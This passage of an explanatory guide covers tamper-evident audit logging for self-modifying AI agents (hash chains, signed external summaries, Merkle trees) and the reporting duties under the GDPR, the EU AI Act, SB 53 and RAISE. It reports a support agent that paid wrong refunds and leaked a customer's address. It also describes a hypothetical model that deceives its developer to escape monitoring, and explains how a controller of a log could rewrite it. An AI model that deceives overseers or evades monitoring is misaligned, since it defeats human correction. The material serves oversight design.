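| Outside effects | Staff cancelled 60 wrong refunds, accepted the loss on 370 and paid 210 that the agent had wrongly refused. 79 breaches needed no action. At 11:10 on 12 June staff found that the agent had given one customer's address to a stranger. They told the customer at 11:30 and the data protection authority on 13 June |
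| Tests afterwards | 13 June. 2,200 disputes on each version: 10% violations on the reference, 10.5% on the restored agent. Equivalent within the margin of 3 points. Normal permissions restored |
| Still open | About 80 violations not found. Self-modification remains off |

The record shows that the approval relied on an audit of 1,000 requests, which is far too few to rule out a doubled violation rate. If the entry had read only "audit passed", nobody could have discovered this weakness later.

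The logging program should write each entry in the table separately, when the event happens. If an entry turns out to be wrong, staff add a correction and leave the original in place.

### Write access and hash chains

The agent and its update program should send events to a separate logging service, using credentials that allow adding entries but not changing or deleting them. Different staff should administer the agent and the log. Where possible, programs around the agent should write the entries. For example, the program that passes refund instructions to the payment provider can record each instruction, even if the agent does not.

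Whoever administers the logging service may still be able to edit the stored file. A hash chain can reveal such an edit. A hash is a fingerprint of the kind used to identify versions. A common method, SHA-256, turns any input into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same result. If *H* stands for the hash calculation and *e* for an entry, the program builds the chain as follows:

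1. It hashes the first entry: *h*₁ = *H*(*e*₁).
2. It joins that hash to the second entry and hashes the two together: *h*₂ = *H*(*h*₁, *e*₂).
3. It continues in the same way, so that *h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ).

An auditor recalculates the hashes and compares them with the stored ones. Suppose someone edits entry 500 of a 1,000-entry log so that the audit appears to have covered 100,000 requests. The entry no longer matches hash 500. Correcting that hash would create a mismatch at hash 501, because each hash depends on the one before.

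However, someone who controls the whole log can change entry 500 and recalculate every hash from there to the end. An ordinary computer can do this for a million entries in seconds, and the new chain will be consistent. Deleting entry 500 and everything after it is even easier, because the first 499 entries of a valid chain are also a valid chain, so no hashes need to be recalculated.

### Signed summaries held outside the company

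An auditor needs an earlier copy of a log's hash to detect whether the log has been rewritten or shortened. Every hour, the logging service can produce a summary with the number of entries, the latest hash and the time, sign it with a private key, and send it to an outside party, such as an audit firm. If a summary covers 800 entries, a log rewritten from entry 500 will have a different hash at entry 800, and a log cut to 499 entries will be too short.

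The signature lets the audit firm prove that the summary came from the operator. It gives little protection without the outside copy, because anyone with the key could sign a summary of a rewritten log. Entries made since the last summary can still be changed, so the service should send an extra summary after important events such as approvals or rollbacks. A dishonest operator could keep two logs and send different summaries to different outsiders, who would discover this only by comparing the summaries.

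The summaries also help establish when things happened. If the audit firm received a summary covering the limit on tolerated decline at 10:00 and the test began at 11:00, the operator cannot have changed the limit after seeing that test's results. The operator could still have run the same test earlier without logging it.

### Merkle trees

To confirm that an entry belongs to a hash chain, an auditor has to follow the chain from that entry to the latest signed hash. With one entry per request, the support agent's log would reach about a million entries in ten and a half days, so checking an early entry could then take about a million steps.

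A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. For a log of eight entries, the program builds one like this:

1. It hashes each entry, which gives eight hashes.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four.
3. It pairs and hashes those four, which gives two.
4. It hashes the last pair. The result is the root, which goes into the signed summary.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator gives the auditor the entry and three hashes: the hash of entry 4 and the combined hashes for entries 1–2 and entries 5–8. The auditor hashes entry 3 and combines the result with the hash of entry 4. Combining that with the hash for entries 1–2 gives the hash for entries 1–4, and combining this with the hash for entries 5–8 gives the root. If this root matches the signed one, entry 3 was in the log when the operator signed the summary.

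Each level halves the number of hashes, so a log of *n* entries needs a proof of about log₂ *n* hashes. A log of about a million (2²⁰) entries needs 20 hashes, which take 640 bytes with SHA-256 at 32 bytes each. Doubling the log adds only one more hash. A similarly short proof can show that a newer log contains all of an older one, unchanged, so the auditor can check that the operator has only added entries.

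The operator can also use such a proof to show a regulator one customer's refund without revealing anyone else's. The program should add a long random value to each entry before hashing it. Without that value, someone could guess a short entry, such as a phone number, and test the guess against the hash.

### What a protected log cannot show

These methods show that nobody has changed an entry since the operator sent a summary covering it, but not that the entry was true when it was written. If a reviewer logs a check of 1,000 replies after reading only 50, the chain will preserve the false figure as reliably as a correct one. An investigator can ask for the 1,000 scored replies, but a determined reviewer could invent those too.

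The operator also can't tell from the log alone whether it is complete, because an event that a program never sends to the logging service leaves no trace there. The operator can look for missing events by comparing the log with records that someone else keeps. If the payment provider lists 10,000 refunds and the log lists only 9,990, either ten refunds bypassed the log or the program that writes the log failed to record them. The logging service can also write an entry every minute, even when nothing happens, so that an outage leaves a visible gap. Neither check would find a private conversation in which a manager told a reviewer to approve the update.

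### Keeping the log out of the rollback

Restoring a backup must not overwrite the audit log. If it did, the staff who run the support agent would lose the list of refunds to review, the record of who ordered the rollback, and the customer deletion requests they have to carry out again in the restored memory.

The log should therefore be in separate storage that the restoration program cannot overwrite, and the rollback should appear in it as new entries. Lonkar's continuous numbering of tests needs the same protection, so a central audit controller assigns the numbers. If someone restored an old copy of the log, the summaries held by the audit firm would show that entries were missing.

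### Personal data in the log

A permanent log can conflict with data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than necessary and gives people a right to have it deleted, with exceptions that include legal obligations and legal claims. Article 2(7) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), generally leaves the GDPR unaffected. An operator therefore cannot keep every conversation indefinitely just because it might be useful as evidence.

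Deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so the entries should not contain personal data. The support agent's log can record a case number, the rule the agent broke, the amount and a hash of the conversation combined with a random value, while the conversation and the random value are stored separately. The company can then delete both without breaking the chain. It can also encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and destroy every copy of the key, including backups, when the data must be deleted. The remaining hash or encrypted text may still count as personal data if someone can link it to the customer, so the company needs legal advice.

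Nobody can check what a conversation contained after it is deleted, so staff should first record what an investigator would need, such as "refund of $45, limit $30". If the customer has brought a claim, the company may be able to keep the conversation until the case ends, with access restricted to the people working on it.

Approvals, fingerprints and test totals contain little personal data, so the operator can keep them much longer than records that contain more. The operator should keep them for at least as long as the version, or anything built from it, is in use. Claude's sampling fault of August 2025 originated in a workaround introduced about eight months earlier. A company that deleted all its records after six months could not have traced the fault to that workaround.

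### The EU AI Act

Most of the EU AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many systems used in hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, and some AI in regulated products. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require its provider (the company that puts it on the market) and its deployer (the organisation that uses it) to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. A rollback could satisfy this duty if the earlier version complied.

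None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. In general, systems already in use by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The provision doesn't specify whether many small changes that a system makes to itself can add up to a significant one, but a complete log will at least let operators show how much their system has changed.

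Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. These are incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rules defining high-risk systems were among those postponed, so the duty probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

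The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the reporting deadlines. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first.

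The provider then has to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect later analysis of the causes. Engineers at xAI and Anthropic have removed lines from prompts to see what changed, and doing this to a live prompt could break the rule. The restriction does not mention corrective action, so a rollback is probably allowed. Even so, the operator should copy the faulty version first, experiment only on the copy, and mention the rollback in the initial report.

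The European Commission was supposed to publish guidance on these reports by August 2025. It released a draft in September 2025, and the Future of Privacy Forum reported in 2026 that there was still no final version. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that sectors with equivalent reporting duties, such as critical infrastructure, would report only violations of fundamental rights under Article 73.

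The support agent is unlikely to be high-risk, because answering delivery questions and issuing refunds are not among the listed uses. Under the 2026 regulation, functions concerned solely with user assistance, service efficiency or convenience are also not safety functions. If the company used a similar agent to decide who could get credit, that agent could be high-risk.

The regulation also allows the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, to order an operator under its supervision to keep all the data and documents needed to assess compliance. The office supervises many systems whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model. Staff therefore need a way to pause any program that automatically deletes old logs.

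### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. A company that only runs a support agent on somebody else's model doesn't have to report under it.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes four kinds of "critical safety incident": unauthorised tampering with a model that causes serious harm, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that leads to injury, and a model's deliberate evasion of its developer's safeguards. An approved self-modifying update is not unauthorised tampering. To count as a critical safety incident, harm from one would have to fit another category. The newsletter *AISN 63 California's SB 53 Passes the Legislature*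 gives the threshold for a catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or destroys property worth over $1 billion.

A developer may have to report a model that evades safeguards even if nobody has been hurt. The statute limits this requirement to deception that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring, happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer might roll back an update because of such deception.

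The developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the report to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. It does not require version fingerprints, restoration steps or later tests, so a developer could file a complete report and still lack the records needed to investigate the fault.

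New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also covers the developers of the most powerful models but gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. A developer subject to both laws would therefore usually have to report to New York first.

### When a rollback leads to a report

Under these laws, the duty to report depends on the harm or dangerous behaviour, so it still applies after a fast rollback, but a precautionary rollback alone does not trigger it.

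| Reason for the rollback | Report required? |
|---|---|
| The support agent's violation rate doubles and it pays wrong refunds | Not under the three AI laws |
| The support agent gives a customer's address to a stranger | Not under the three AI laws, but possibly under the GDPR |
| Tests before activation show that a hiring system's update discriminates by sex | No, because it has affected no applicants |
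| In 2028, a live hiring system in the EU unlawfully rejects applicants because of their sex | Yes, within 15 days under the EU AI Act |
| In 2028, an update to a high-risk system for sorting emergency calls in the EU contributes to a death | Yes, within 10 days under the EU AI Act |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test, and this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Yes, within 15 days under SB 53, even without an injury |

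The GDPR gives the company 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify the data protection authority about the disclosed address, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In the sample record, staff discovered the disclosure at 11:10 on 12 June, so the deadline was 11:10 on 15 June. The company reported it on 13 June, and the log entry for the discovery lets it prove that it met the deadline.
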